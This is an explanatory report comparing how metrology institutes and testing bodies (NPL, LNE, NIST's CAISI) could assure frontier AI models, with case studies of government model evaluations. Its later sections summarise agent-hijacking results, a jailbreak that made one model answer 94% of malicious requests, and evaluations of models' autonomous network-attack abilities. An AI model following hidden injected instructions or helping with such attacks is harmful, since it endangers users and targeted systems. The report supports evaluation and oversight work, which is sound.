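# What applied research institutes and testing bodies contribute to frontier AI assurance

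## What do testing bodies do, and what does a frontier model need tested?

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Laboratories, certification bodies and national measurement institutes have long done this for goods such as kettles, lifts and medical instruments. Several now also offer to evaluate artificial intelligence, and some ask for a role in checking frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task and be built into many products, and nobody fixes a single purpose for it in advance.

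These organizations want to join the work of assurance, which means producing evidence that justifies confidence in a claim about a system, and checking that evidence. For AI, much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. The older testing bodies bring methods developed for physical products. How useful those methods are for a frontier model depends on how ordinary testing works and on what people want to know about the model.

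### Three kinds of institution

A national metrology institute maintains a country's measurement standards. Britain's is the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which dates from 1900. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* names counterparts including PTB in Germany, LNE in France, KRISS in South Korea and NIST in the United States. These institutes supply measurement references and methods. They can tell a laboratory how inaccurate its instruments are, but they do not usually rule on whether a product is fit to sell. Similarly, NPL wants to develop ways of testing AI systems but considers ongoing conformity assessment of algorithms probably outside a metrology institute's remit.

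A certification body confirms in writing that something meets stated requirements. The British Standards Institution (BSI) is one, and the TÜV companies do similar work in Germany. BSI describes certification as confirmation from a third party, which an organisation obtains by going through an audit. The requirements usually come from a published standard or a law. The certifier's job is to check against those requirements, so a certificate is only as informative as they are.

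Applied-research institutes develop new test methods for industry. The obvious European example is Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a network of institutes that earns part of its income from research contracts with companies. When a manufacturer has a new kind of sensor, there may be no agreed test for it. One of these institutes can devise a test, try it on real parts and, if it works, propose it to a standards committee.

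Organisations do not always keep to one function. LNE issues certificates as well as maintaining measurement standards, and NPL sells calibrations to paying customers.

### One thermometer, from national reference to recall

A clinical thermometer is one of the simplest products this system handles. A nurse reads 38.4 °C and acts on it, usually without thinking about the work behind the number.

Pure water, ice and water vapour can coexist at only one temperature, 0.01 °C, so a sealed glass cell that holds all three gives the same temperature in any laboratory. NIST includes this point among the references for calibrating thermometers, along with the melting or freezing points of metals such as gallium, tin and silver. NPL maintains Britain's national temperature standards from about −269 °C to 3000 °C and demonstrates their uncertainties through comparisons with other countries, according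 to its *Temperature and humidity*. NPL also offers to compare other laboratories' reference cells with the national standards, according to its *Temperature fixed-point cells*.

Calibration links an instrument to a reference of known value by comparing the two and recording the difference. A*STAR's *Calibration of Clinical Thermometer for Human Temperature Measurements* describes the procedure used in Singapore for an oral thermometer. A technician immerses it in a temperature-controlled water bath beside a reference thermometer and compares the two readings. An ear thermometer senses thermal radiation, so the technician points it at a blackbody source, which emits an accurately known amount.

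A reading is traceable when an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations links it to an agreed reference. NIST's *Mercury Thermometer Alternatives* sets three conditions: the chain runs back to the national standards, every step has a known and documented uncertainty, and a quality system keeps the equipment accurate. NIST does not monitor claims of traceability but leaves users to judge them, and it advises against treating traceability records as private or proprietary. It also warns that "certified" has no official definition when sellers apply it to thermometers, and that the certificate often contains less information than a calibration report.

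Measurement uncertainty is a stated range that contains the true value with a given level of confidence. NPL's *Clinical thermometer systems* gives the limit in the relevant international standard as ±0.3 °C (k = 2) for a newly made clinical thermometer. Here k = 2 means that this limit is twice the standard uncertainty of 0.15 °C, which gives about 95% confidence if the errors follow a normal distribution. A reading of 38.0 °C then means that the true temperature is between 37.7 and 38.3 °C at that level of confidence, counting only the thermometer's own error.

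Other errors also contribute, and independent ones combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A display that rounds to the nearest 0.1 °C adds a standard uncertainty of 0.05/√3, or about 0.03 °C, which widens the total range only from ±0.30 to ±0.31 °C. Careless use or the choice of body site can cause much larger errors.

For a forehead thermometer, for example, the measurand (the exact quantity a measurement is meant to determine) is the temperature inside the body, but the sensor receives radiation from the skin. The maker builds in an empirical correlation between the two, and A*STAR notes that sweat, makeup and air conditioning can all disrupt it. Even perfect calibration against a blackbody would not fix this.

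Instruments also go out of calibration because their electronics drift or because people drop them, sometimes with no visible damage. NIST gives one year as the typical first interval before rechecking. The owner then adjusts that interval based on the instrument's history.

A product test goes further than calibration by checking whether the design stays accurate where people will use it. NPL can put its calibration system inside an environmental chamber, vary the surrounding air from 15 to 45 °C and the relative humidity from 20% to 80%, and time the thermometer's response to heating and cooling. Testers often work on a sample, and one unit can represent thousands because they leave the factory nearly identical.

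Inspection relies more on looking and judgement. ILNAS's *Conformity Assessment* (2024), an overview from Luxembourg's standards and accreditation institute, defines it as examining an object and determining whether it meets detailed requirements or, based on professional judgement, general ones. An inspector might open a carton of thermometers and check that each carries a maker's address, a model number and a lot number.

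Certification then turns the findings into a statement that others can use. Under European product law, a notified body is a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated to carry out legally required checks. A digital thermometer counts as a medical device, as Which? points out, so its CE mark (the maker's sign that it meets European rules) needs a four-digit number. MHRA's *Infrared (IR) thermometers*, a 2021 warning from the British medicines and devices regulator, told buyers to look for that number because it identifies the notified body that assessed the device. The rules applied because the sellers claimed a medical use. Requirements under product law depend on a device's intended purpose, the use for which the provider supplies it, so a similar sensor for checking ovens would face different ones.

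Accreditation bodies check the certifiers and laboratories themselves. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial for a defined scope; the Department for Business and Trade's *Accreditation* calls it "checking the checkers". Britain recognises one national accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). UKAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says accreditation takes six to twelve months from application, followed by an assessment every year and a full reassessment every fourth year. Accreditation bodies in different countries evaluate one another so that a certificate issued in one country can be accepted in another. UKAS says that accreditation indicates competence and integrity but does not guarantee that the accredited body will maintain a particular level of performance. In many sectors, certifiers can also operate legally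 without accreditation.

Market surveillance deals with faulty thermometers that still reach the shops. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one lot of ear thermometers read 2 °C too high, nearly seven times the permitted uncertainty. The company recalled the lot, and MHRA's *Thermometer recall* asked the public to check their lot numbers, as an estimated 1,000 devices were still in circulation. In an earlier case, Gaffney's *MHRA Warns of Counterfeit Medical Devices* (2012) reported that the regulator had seized more than 400 cheap digital thermometers that gave wrong readings and lacked proper CE marking. At least one patient had needed urgent hospital treatment after a prolonged fever.

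The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write the four international standards that govern the bodies along this chain.

- ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories. ISO/IEC (2017) require them to be competent and impartial and to operate consistently.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC (2015) ask these certifiers for competence, consistency and impartiality in their audits.
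- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services, and BSI summarises its demands in nearly the same words: competence, consistent operation, impartiality.
- ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organisers of proficiency testing, in which several laboratories receive the same test item and the organiser compares their results. ISO/IEC (2023) require competence and impartiality of the organiser and consistent running of the scheme.

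None of the four specifies how accurate a thermometer must be. ILNAS places requirements for assessors and requirements for the object being assessed at separate levels of the system, and different committees write them. A country could therefore accredit laboratories for AI under ISO/IEC 17025 without having agreed on what a safe model is.

### What people want to know about a frontier model

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors cover four groups of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security failures, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a model can do harm inside the developer even if it is never sold. This work divides into five tasks, according to what a tester would have to examine.

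Dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a biological weapon, get the most attention. An evaluator tests for them by giving the model tools and repeated attempts at tasks that approximate these activities. Trying to bring out the model's full ability is called elicitation. If elicitation is weak, a low score is weak evidence of what someone more skilled could get the model to do.

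A model's behavioural tendencies need separate testing from its capabilities, because a model may be able to deceive its user but hardly ever do so. The tester wants to know what the model does, and how often, when nobody has asked it to misbehave, across many situations, including rare ones in which it might pursue the wrong goal.

Refusal training, input and output filters, and account monitoring are safeguards that keep users away from a model's dangerous abilities. Testing bodies test them by attacking them. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more skilled team, or the same team with another month, might have succeeded.

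The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Most of the evidence on the weights' security lies in access controls, hardware and staff procedures, which a tester can learn little about by questioning the model.

The last task is to assess how the developer manages risk, including who decides to release a model, on what evidence, and who has the power to stop the release. Auditors would need governance records and interviews with staff. Of the five tasks, this is the closest to ordinary certification of management systems.

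In late 2026 developers do most of the testing themselves. They have the staff, the computing power and the earliest access to the model. Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and specialist evaluators also test some models before release. Among the specialists, the non-profit METR measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour. In January 2026, though, most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers that gave deeper access did so under individually negotiated contracts, and could influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor published.

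Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the British AI assurance market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the whole market, which covers AI of every kind, and put their gross value added at about £1.01 billion in 2024.

Self-testing can be legitimate. Conformity assessment distinguishes a first party, which makes the product, from a second party with an interest in it, such as a customer, and an independent third party. ILNAS accepts that first-party assessment can be enough for simple, low-risk products, and also for new and complex ones whose maker has better skills and equipment than any outside body. The second case sounds much like that of a frontier developer, but it requires the maker to have an accredited in-house department that is independent of the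 people who design, produce and sell the product. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues still listed an accreditation programme for auditors as something to be built.

Traditional testing bodies have so far played little part in this discussion. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, of whom one lists UL Solutions, a long-established product-testing company, as an affiliation and none lists a metrology institute. An author list is weak evidence, but it fits the general picture.

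### When a practice transfers

A method for testing products will work for a general-purpose model if the conditions it depends on also hold for the model. The thermometer example shows what those conditions are.

| Practice | Why it works for a thermometer | What would have to hold for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and traceability | Temperature is a defined quantity, and any laboratory can reproduce the reference | A defined quantity for, say, hacking ability, and an agreed reference for it |
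| Product testing | The use is known, so the tester can list the conditions that matter | A set of uses that testers can list or sample fairly |
| Sampling and periodic rechecks | Units are nearly identical, drift is slow, and the sensor responds in the water bath as it does in a mouth | The model in service behaves like the model under test, for as long as anyone relies on the result |
| Certification | Written requirements exist, and the assessor can examine whatever they cover | Requirements specific enough to fail, and access to the evidence |
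| Accreditation | Assessors can judge a laboratory against settled methods | Evaluation methods stable enough for such a judgement |
| Market surveillance | Lot numbers identify the faulty units, and owners can send them back | A way to trace a faulty model and withdraw it from use |

The answer can differ between rows and between the five tasks. Showing that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon requires something close to a unit for measuring capability and a list of everything the model might do, while an audit of who can access the model's weights requires neither.

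## What have the British and French metrology institutes built for AI?

France's LNE has worked on testing specialised AI products since 2008 and has equipment, staff and customers for it. Its work on general-purpose models is more recent and much smaller. Britain's NPL won a four-year government contract in January 2026 to improve AI testing, with a stated focus on highly capable systems. Its new centre has so far produced mostly plans and discussion.

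### What LNE's 1,500 evaluations covered

LNE opened in 1901 to carry out measurements and tests for French industry. The state owns it, but it earns nearly 80% of its income from about 5,000 customers. Its largest contract, worth about €2 million a year, is to check breathalysers for the interior ministry. These figures come from *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* (de Mercey and Pillet, 2025), a report by two government inspectors.

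LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in language processing, image processing and robotics, an average of roughly 90 a year since 2008. The total is good evidence that LNE has long experience but weak evidence of how much testing it has done, because LNE doesn't say what counts as one evaluation. A comparison of ten speech recognisers on the same recordings might count as one or ten.

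Almost all the AI systems LNE gives as examples have a narrow purpose. LNE tells prospective customers that it has assessed video surveillance systems, air traffic management, voice assistants and medical devices that contain AI. It also offers to test machine translation, character recognition and the voice comparison tools that forensic experts use. LNE lists several of these under the heading "Technical expertise in general-purpose generative AI", although a forensic voice comparison tool has a fixed purpose.

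### One evaluation, from task to report

LNE has its own software for evaluating speech transcription, so transcription is a useful example of how LNE works. Suppose a company sells a program that turns recorded interviews into text. The figures below are invented, but the steps follow the service LNE describes.

LNE and the company first agree on an evaluation plan that defines the task. The program might only have to transcribe the words, or also mark who is speaking and pick out the names of people and places. A police force would probably need to know who spoke, while a subtitling company might not.

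Next, the testers need test data. The recordings should resemble those the program will transcribe in use, and LNE checks whether a data set is complete and representative. The testers also have to leave out any recordings the developer used for training, since the program could do well on those without being good at transcription.

Annotators listen to each recording and write a reference transcript, which serves as the correct answer. They follow rules on details such as whether "um" counts as a word and whether "20" matches "twenty". Without these rules, the score would depend partly on who annotated the recordings. LNE has a tool called Datomatic for organising the data and building the reference.

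A second tool, Evalomatic, compares the program's output with the reference. The usual metric for transcription is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words in the reference. If a program gets 40 words wrong, misses 25 and adds 15 in a 1,000-word interview, its error rate is 80/1,000, or 8%. The formula gives every error the same weight, although a missing "not" can reverse what a witness said. LNE therefore offers help choosing metrics that suit the system and its use and that make the cause of poor results easier to trace.

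The testers then look at influencing factors, meaning conditions that change the result. For transcription, these include background noise, accents, cheap microphones and people talking over one another. An average error rate of 8% could combine 4% in a quiet office with 20% in the street, so the testers need to report the results for each condition separately.

Finally, LNE sends the customer a test report. The customer can use it to improve the program or include it in the documents that a notified body examines.

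The reference transcript serves the same purpose as the reference thermometer in the water bath. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon has no equivalent, because there is no complete list of correct answers and the outcome also depends on the novice.

### LE.IA, a laboratory mainly for robots

LNE conceived its test platform, LE.IA (Laboratoire d'évaluation de l'intelligence artificielle), in 2018. De Mercey and Pillet describe three parts of the platform.

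| Platform | What LNE tests | Status in the 2025 inspection report |
|---|---|---|
| LE.IA Simulation | The algorithm alone, in a virtual environment with up to several million variations | In use since 2023 |
| LE.IA Immersion | A real robot inside a projected virtual scene | Opened in May 2024 |
| LE.IA Action | A real robot on rough ground, in mazes and with handles and valves | Planned for "the coming years" |

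In Immersion, the robot stands in front of a 300° screen while a motion-capture system feeds its movements back into the simulation. This lets LNE measure delays and battery limits that a purely virtual test would miss. LNE describes Action to customers in the present tense, although the inspectors listed it as a future facility. *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l'IA*, a presentation by Delaborde, the head of LNE's AI evaluation department, adds a fourth part for tests on databases, where tasks like transcription would fit.

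Immersion was inexpensive by AI standards. De Mercey and Pillet put its funding at €1.5 million, though the contributions they list add up to nearly €1.67 million. The largest, €750,000, came from the European Union through a programme that subsidises AI testing for companies. LNE contributed €347,000 of its own money.

Very little of this equipment would help test a frontier language model. The simulation platform comes closest, because people who evaluate AI agents also run them repeatedly in a controlled software environment under varied conditions. But LNE built its platform to see how machines move and react.

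### What the inspectors thought

De Mercey and Pillet concluded that LNE was "at a crossroads" in AI, with lively research but slow commercial results. In 2024 its AI research brought in €1.153 million from 19 study contracts, €120,000 more than in 2023. That was about 2% of LNE's turnover of €54.8 million, not counting its commercial AI work.

The commercial side stalled that year when public contracts ended and LNE could not replace them. LNE admitted to the inspectors that the business it expected had not arrived, and that public authorities requested more AI work than companies did. The inspectors partly blamed uncertainty about the EU's AI Act, especially among smaller firms. Even if a testing body builds a laboratory before the law requires testing, customers may wait until they know what they will have to prove.

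LNE had 589 employees at the end of 2024, of whom 120 worked in research. It plans to grow its staff by at most 5%, or about 29 people, by the end of 2030. Those people will be split between AI evaluation and LNE's other activities, which leaves few to check frontier models.

State funding for French metrology fell by nearly 20% in real terms between 2014 and 2024, and LNE used €1.2 million of its commercial profit to cover the 2024 shortfall in its public-service work. It also cut its experts' time on standards committees to 7,585 hours, against a target of 11,000, but kept its place on the AI committees. The inspectors put France's annual metrology budget at €25 million and Britain's at €85 million, though they warned that countries organise this work differently.

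The institute as a whole did better the following year. LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2025* reports that commercial turnover grew by 3% and research contracts reached a record €7.4 million. Those contracts cover every subject LNE works on, including quantum technology. Commercial growth was strongest in metrology, where nuclear, defence and aerospace customers helped raise activity by 10%.

### General-purpose models and INESIA

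LNE made its most ambitious commitment on general-purpose models in May 2024, when it signed an agreement with Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. LNE's *AI* (2024), the announcement of the deal, gives three aims:

- research on security risks and on methods, protocols and metrics for evaluating general-purpose models;
- new tests and test facilities for companies and public bodies, with priority for uses that the AI Act covers;
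- a recurring international campaign to certify how well general-purpose models perform on generic and specific tasks.

The campaign would be the closest of these to a certification service for frontier models, although a model can perform well on a set of tasks without being safe. In its account of its AI work in 2025, LNE did not report holding such a campaign.

The French government then inaugurated INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit. INESIA brings together existing organisations and has no legal structure of its own. The government's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it. LNE and Inria share the technical work with ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation.

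INESIA's missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, make advanced models secure and support regulation. LNE's experience fits the first mission best, while the second is closer to ANSSI's ordinary work. INESIA's members had cooperated on security before. ANSSI (2025) describes a cyber-risk analysis of AI that the agency produced with LNE, Inria, PEReN and others, and that 19 countries signed.

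INESIA started without a new budget. De Mercey and Pillet reported that its funding would come from existing programmes, notably an unspent €36 million for a "grand challenge" on AI evaluation. In early 2025 LNE was still waiting for a roadmap from INESIA's leaders.

Work began that year, when LNE contributed to a public leaderboard that ranks large language models by how well they suit French language and culture, and took part in an international study of how evaluations differ across ten languages. LNE had already compared the performance of language models in different languages in a 2024 project.

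These evaluations cover general-purpose models, and they matter to a French ministry choosing a chatbot. They stay close to LNE's long experience in language processing. They address everyday performance far more than whether a model could break into a network or whether thieves could copy its weights.

LNE has also joined several European groups that are still developing their methods. In April 2025 it entered the evaluators' group of the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, to help harmonise test methods. In the NoLeFa project, it is developing evaluation tools for market surveillance authorities and choosing the case studies to try them on. It co-leads the design of a network of test centres for language models, with applications in energy, telecommunications, tourism, public services and science.

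In late 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported that INESIA, the French national institute, published its first output on 7 December. INESIA had existed for 22 months by then.

### The missing units

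The slow start has a technical cause as well as a financial one, and LNE has discussed it openly. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), based near Paris, coordinates measurement standards between countries. In October 2024, LNE's head of AI evaluation gave a talk on generative AI to the directors of national metrology institutes. The slides, *Enhancing control of generative AI through metrology* (Delaborde, 2024), go through the ordinary principles of metrology one at a time to assess whether each applies to generative AI.

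Most of the questions are still open. Delaborde points out that researchers' commonly accepted metrics are not units of measurement. A percentage of correct answers depends on the questions, whereas a degree Celsius does not depend on the patient. Traceability needs reference methods, and Delaborde asks what those would be for systems with so many applications and contexts. Accuracy needs reference values, which are also missing.

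Software test benches are hard to calibrate. A laboratory can check its water bath against a national temperature standard, but there is no national standard for the rain it simulates to test a robot's camera.

Delaborde was blunter in the French presentation, saying that people often regard AI evaluation methods as empirical and subjective, with uncertainties that build up uncontrolled. The remark deserves some weight because Delaborde's own department sells evaluations. LNE's transcription scores can still be used to compare two programs fairly if both are tested on the same recordings with the same rules, even if the scores have no meaning outside that test.

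The talk was one expert's presentation, not a BIPM position on generative AI. An NPL scientist co-chairs a BIPM task group on data quality, but the group covers data across all of metrology.

### NPL's new centre

NPL's earlier AI work was also narrow. TechUK (2025), the British technology trade association, mentions its work on data quality and the safety of biometric systems. One NPL scientist tests the facial recognition systems that police use and reports how their performance varies between demographic groups. This is a good example of what a metrology institute can do, because the task is clear and the testers know who is in each photograph.

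The Centre for AI Measurement is meant to go further. The public contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the work at £10.5 million excluding VAT for the period from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030, or about £2.6 million a year. The department awarded the contract to NPL without a competition, saying that technical reasons left no reasonable alternative. The centre is part of a government AI assurance fund that ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* puts at £11 million, only slightly more than the contract.

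The department set NPL four tasks:

- establish a centre of excellence that speeds up the creation of new tools for testing and evaluating AI;
- run research on good practice, evaluation and performance measures, "with a focus on highly capable AI systems";
- help companies to develop, validate and verify new assurance products and services;
- coordinate the sharing of knowledge within the assurance sector, among measurement scientists and with international partners.

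Only the research task mentions highly capable systems. The phrase probably includes frontier models, but none of the four tasks commits NPL to testing one. The performance targets are also modest: at least three research outputs a year, and at least three collaborative projects or industry events in total. NPL could meet the research target with 12 papers over four years.

When NPL announced the centre in January 2026, it stressed helping companies and researchers develop assurance tools and bring them to market faster. NPL would supply methods to other testers, as it usually does, but the methods' value for frontier models will depend on whether the people who test those models adopt them.

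NPL's first publication on the subject that year came from a meeting held in October 2025, before the contract began. *Getting the Measure of AI* (Wright, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the meeting's talks and discussions, so it contains expert opinion and no new test results. Hoffmann, who heads the new centre, draws five principles from it in an article with the same title. One is to evaluate AI according to its intended purpose and the consequences of failure. Another is to measure the real-world effects of whole systems instead of measuring models.

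Both principles make sense for a hospital buying a diagnostic tool. They are less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a frontier model, because most of the model's uses don't exist yet.

In September 2026, five months into the contract, NPL asked the public which testing problems it should tackle first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, says the call covered methods, measures, tools and testing infrastructure, and closed on 9 October. Asking users first is reasonable with more than three years left on the contract, but it also means the centre had not settled its priorities by the autumn.

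NPL scheduled the official launch for 10 November. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists two short talks on AI measurement protocols, which shared a 20-minute slot and were the most technical items on the programme. One was titled "AI measurement protocols in action", so NPL presumably has at least some procedures to show. The listed speakers came from government, research, consultancies, industry groups and an AI security company, but none from a frontier developer.

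One speaker was a deputy director of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which already tests frontier models. AISI also belongs to an international network with nine other members, including France. The network began in 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and has since added "measurement" to its name. It completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). AISI could bring NPL's methods into frontier testing if the two organisations work together beyond a panel discussion.

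## Which governments test frontier models inside a metrology institute?

Among the United States, Britain, France and Germany, only the United States has put its main public team for testing frontier models inside its metrology institute, NIST. Britain built a new institute outside its metrology institute, NPL, and Germany decided in 2026 to create a separate one too. France shares the work among existing bodies, including its metrology institute, LNE. NIST's record is therefore the best evidence on whether a metrology institute is a good place for such a team, although the effects of being inside NIST are hard to separate from those of American politics.

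| Country | Who tests frontier models | Part played by the metrology institute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI, a centre within NIST, with the National Security Agency in charge of classified cyber tests | NIST is the host |
| Britain | The AI Security Institute | NPL develops methods under a separate contract |
| France | INESIA, a federation of existing bodies | LNE shares the technical work with three others |
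| Germany | A new AI security institute, agreed in 2026 | PTB is not the host |

### CAISI's mandate, agreements and money

NIST's centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay inside NIST. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The centre's published model evaluations date from its time as CAISI.

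The official case for NIST rests on its experience with measurement. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's blog, cite the administration's AI Action Plan, which directs NIST to lead the science of measuring and evaluating AI models. The plan also gives CAISI a more political job, publishing evaluations of frontier models from China. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* adds that CAISI must assess the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. Metrology institutes routinely compare instruments from different countries, but they aren't usually asked to assess competition between those countries.

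American developers work with the centre voluntarily. It has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities such as offensive hacking, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST also lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to evaluate AI when the government buys it.

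This cooperation has given CAISI access to model versions that ordinary customers cannot get. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that Chinese model with versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that had their system-level safeguards switched off. With the safeguards on, the test would partly have measured the developers' filters. The refusals that the developers had trained into the models stayed in place. CAISI's scores could therefore still understate what a thief could do with stolen weights, since further training can remove refusals.

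The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that calls the centre "tiny". If one specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

Its staffing has been unstable too. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in February that NIST's plan to dismiss its probationary employees would gut the institute. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director in April 2026 and then changed its mind. It chose Chris Fall instead, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July, and in November NIST's director was still running both NIST and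 the institute.

### The DeepSeek comparison of 2025

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. All seven are now well behind the frontier, but the study shows how CAISI interpreted its mandate. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

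The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American models. With a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

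A gap of 94% to 8% is too wide to put down to chance, but the presentation was less convincing as neutral measurement. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI also counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers. A buyer might well want to know that, but the announcement gave no matching figure for official American narratives.

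The next DeepSeek evaluation, in May 2026, offers better evidence of independence. CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek V4 Pro look bad. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's, which included unpublished tasks, it was closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5. CAISI was also evidently willing to publish a result that favoured a Chinese product. It reported that the model cost less to run than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, after finding DeepSeek's models more expensive in 2025.

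To combine scores from different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed item response theory from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results together, then rescales ability so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 ± 28. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance. The scale is useful for ranking models, but a score depends on the tasks CAISI included and on the equal weight it gave to five subjects.

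### Kimi K3, assessed in a week

CAISI published its most recent evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), of Kimi K3, on 23 July 2026 and updated it in August. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. Moonshot could not take the weights back after that, so a test beforehand was more useful than a longer one afterwards.

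*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied mainly on two tests. The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

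The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models had finished it in six and seven of ten.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a way in that its designers left on purpose. The sample is also small. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps completed is a better guide than the single complete attack.

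The scores for GLM-5.2 show how sensitive these measurements can be. CAISI's report of 8 July gave the model 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench, but the joint assessment gave it 24%. The difference is nearly three times the stated uncertainty. Neither publication explains it, though a calibration laboratory would be expected to investigate such a discrepancy. A change in the software around the model or in the number of attempts could easily account for it.

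The GLM-5.2 report was broader and also covered safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for working attacks without stating a bad motive. A certifier who tried only the first set of requests would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

### NIST's blind tests

NIST also launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026, which is closer to ordinary metrology than most of CAISI's work. According to Defense One, a data provider gives NIST a data set that has never been public and a meaningful task for models to perform on it. Developers can submit their models, and NIST runs them on this blind data in an isolated testbed and scores them all with the same metrics.

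This addresses the problem that a model may have seen the test material in training, which LNE also faces when it tests transcription. It also resembles proficiency testing, but with models as the participants instead of laboratories.

AITE's first tasks, due from August 2026, involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A hospital or fire service could use the results to find out which model analyses its images best. The tasks do not cover hacking, weapons, deception or the security of model weights. AITE might later add tasks on these subjects, but a frontier developer may hesitate to place its most valuable model on another organisation's testbed.

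### Classified tests and unpublished results

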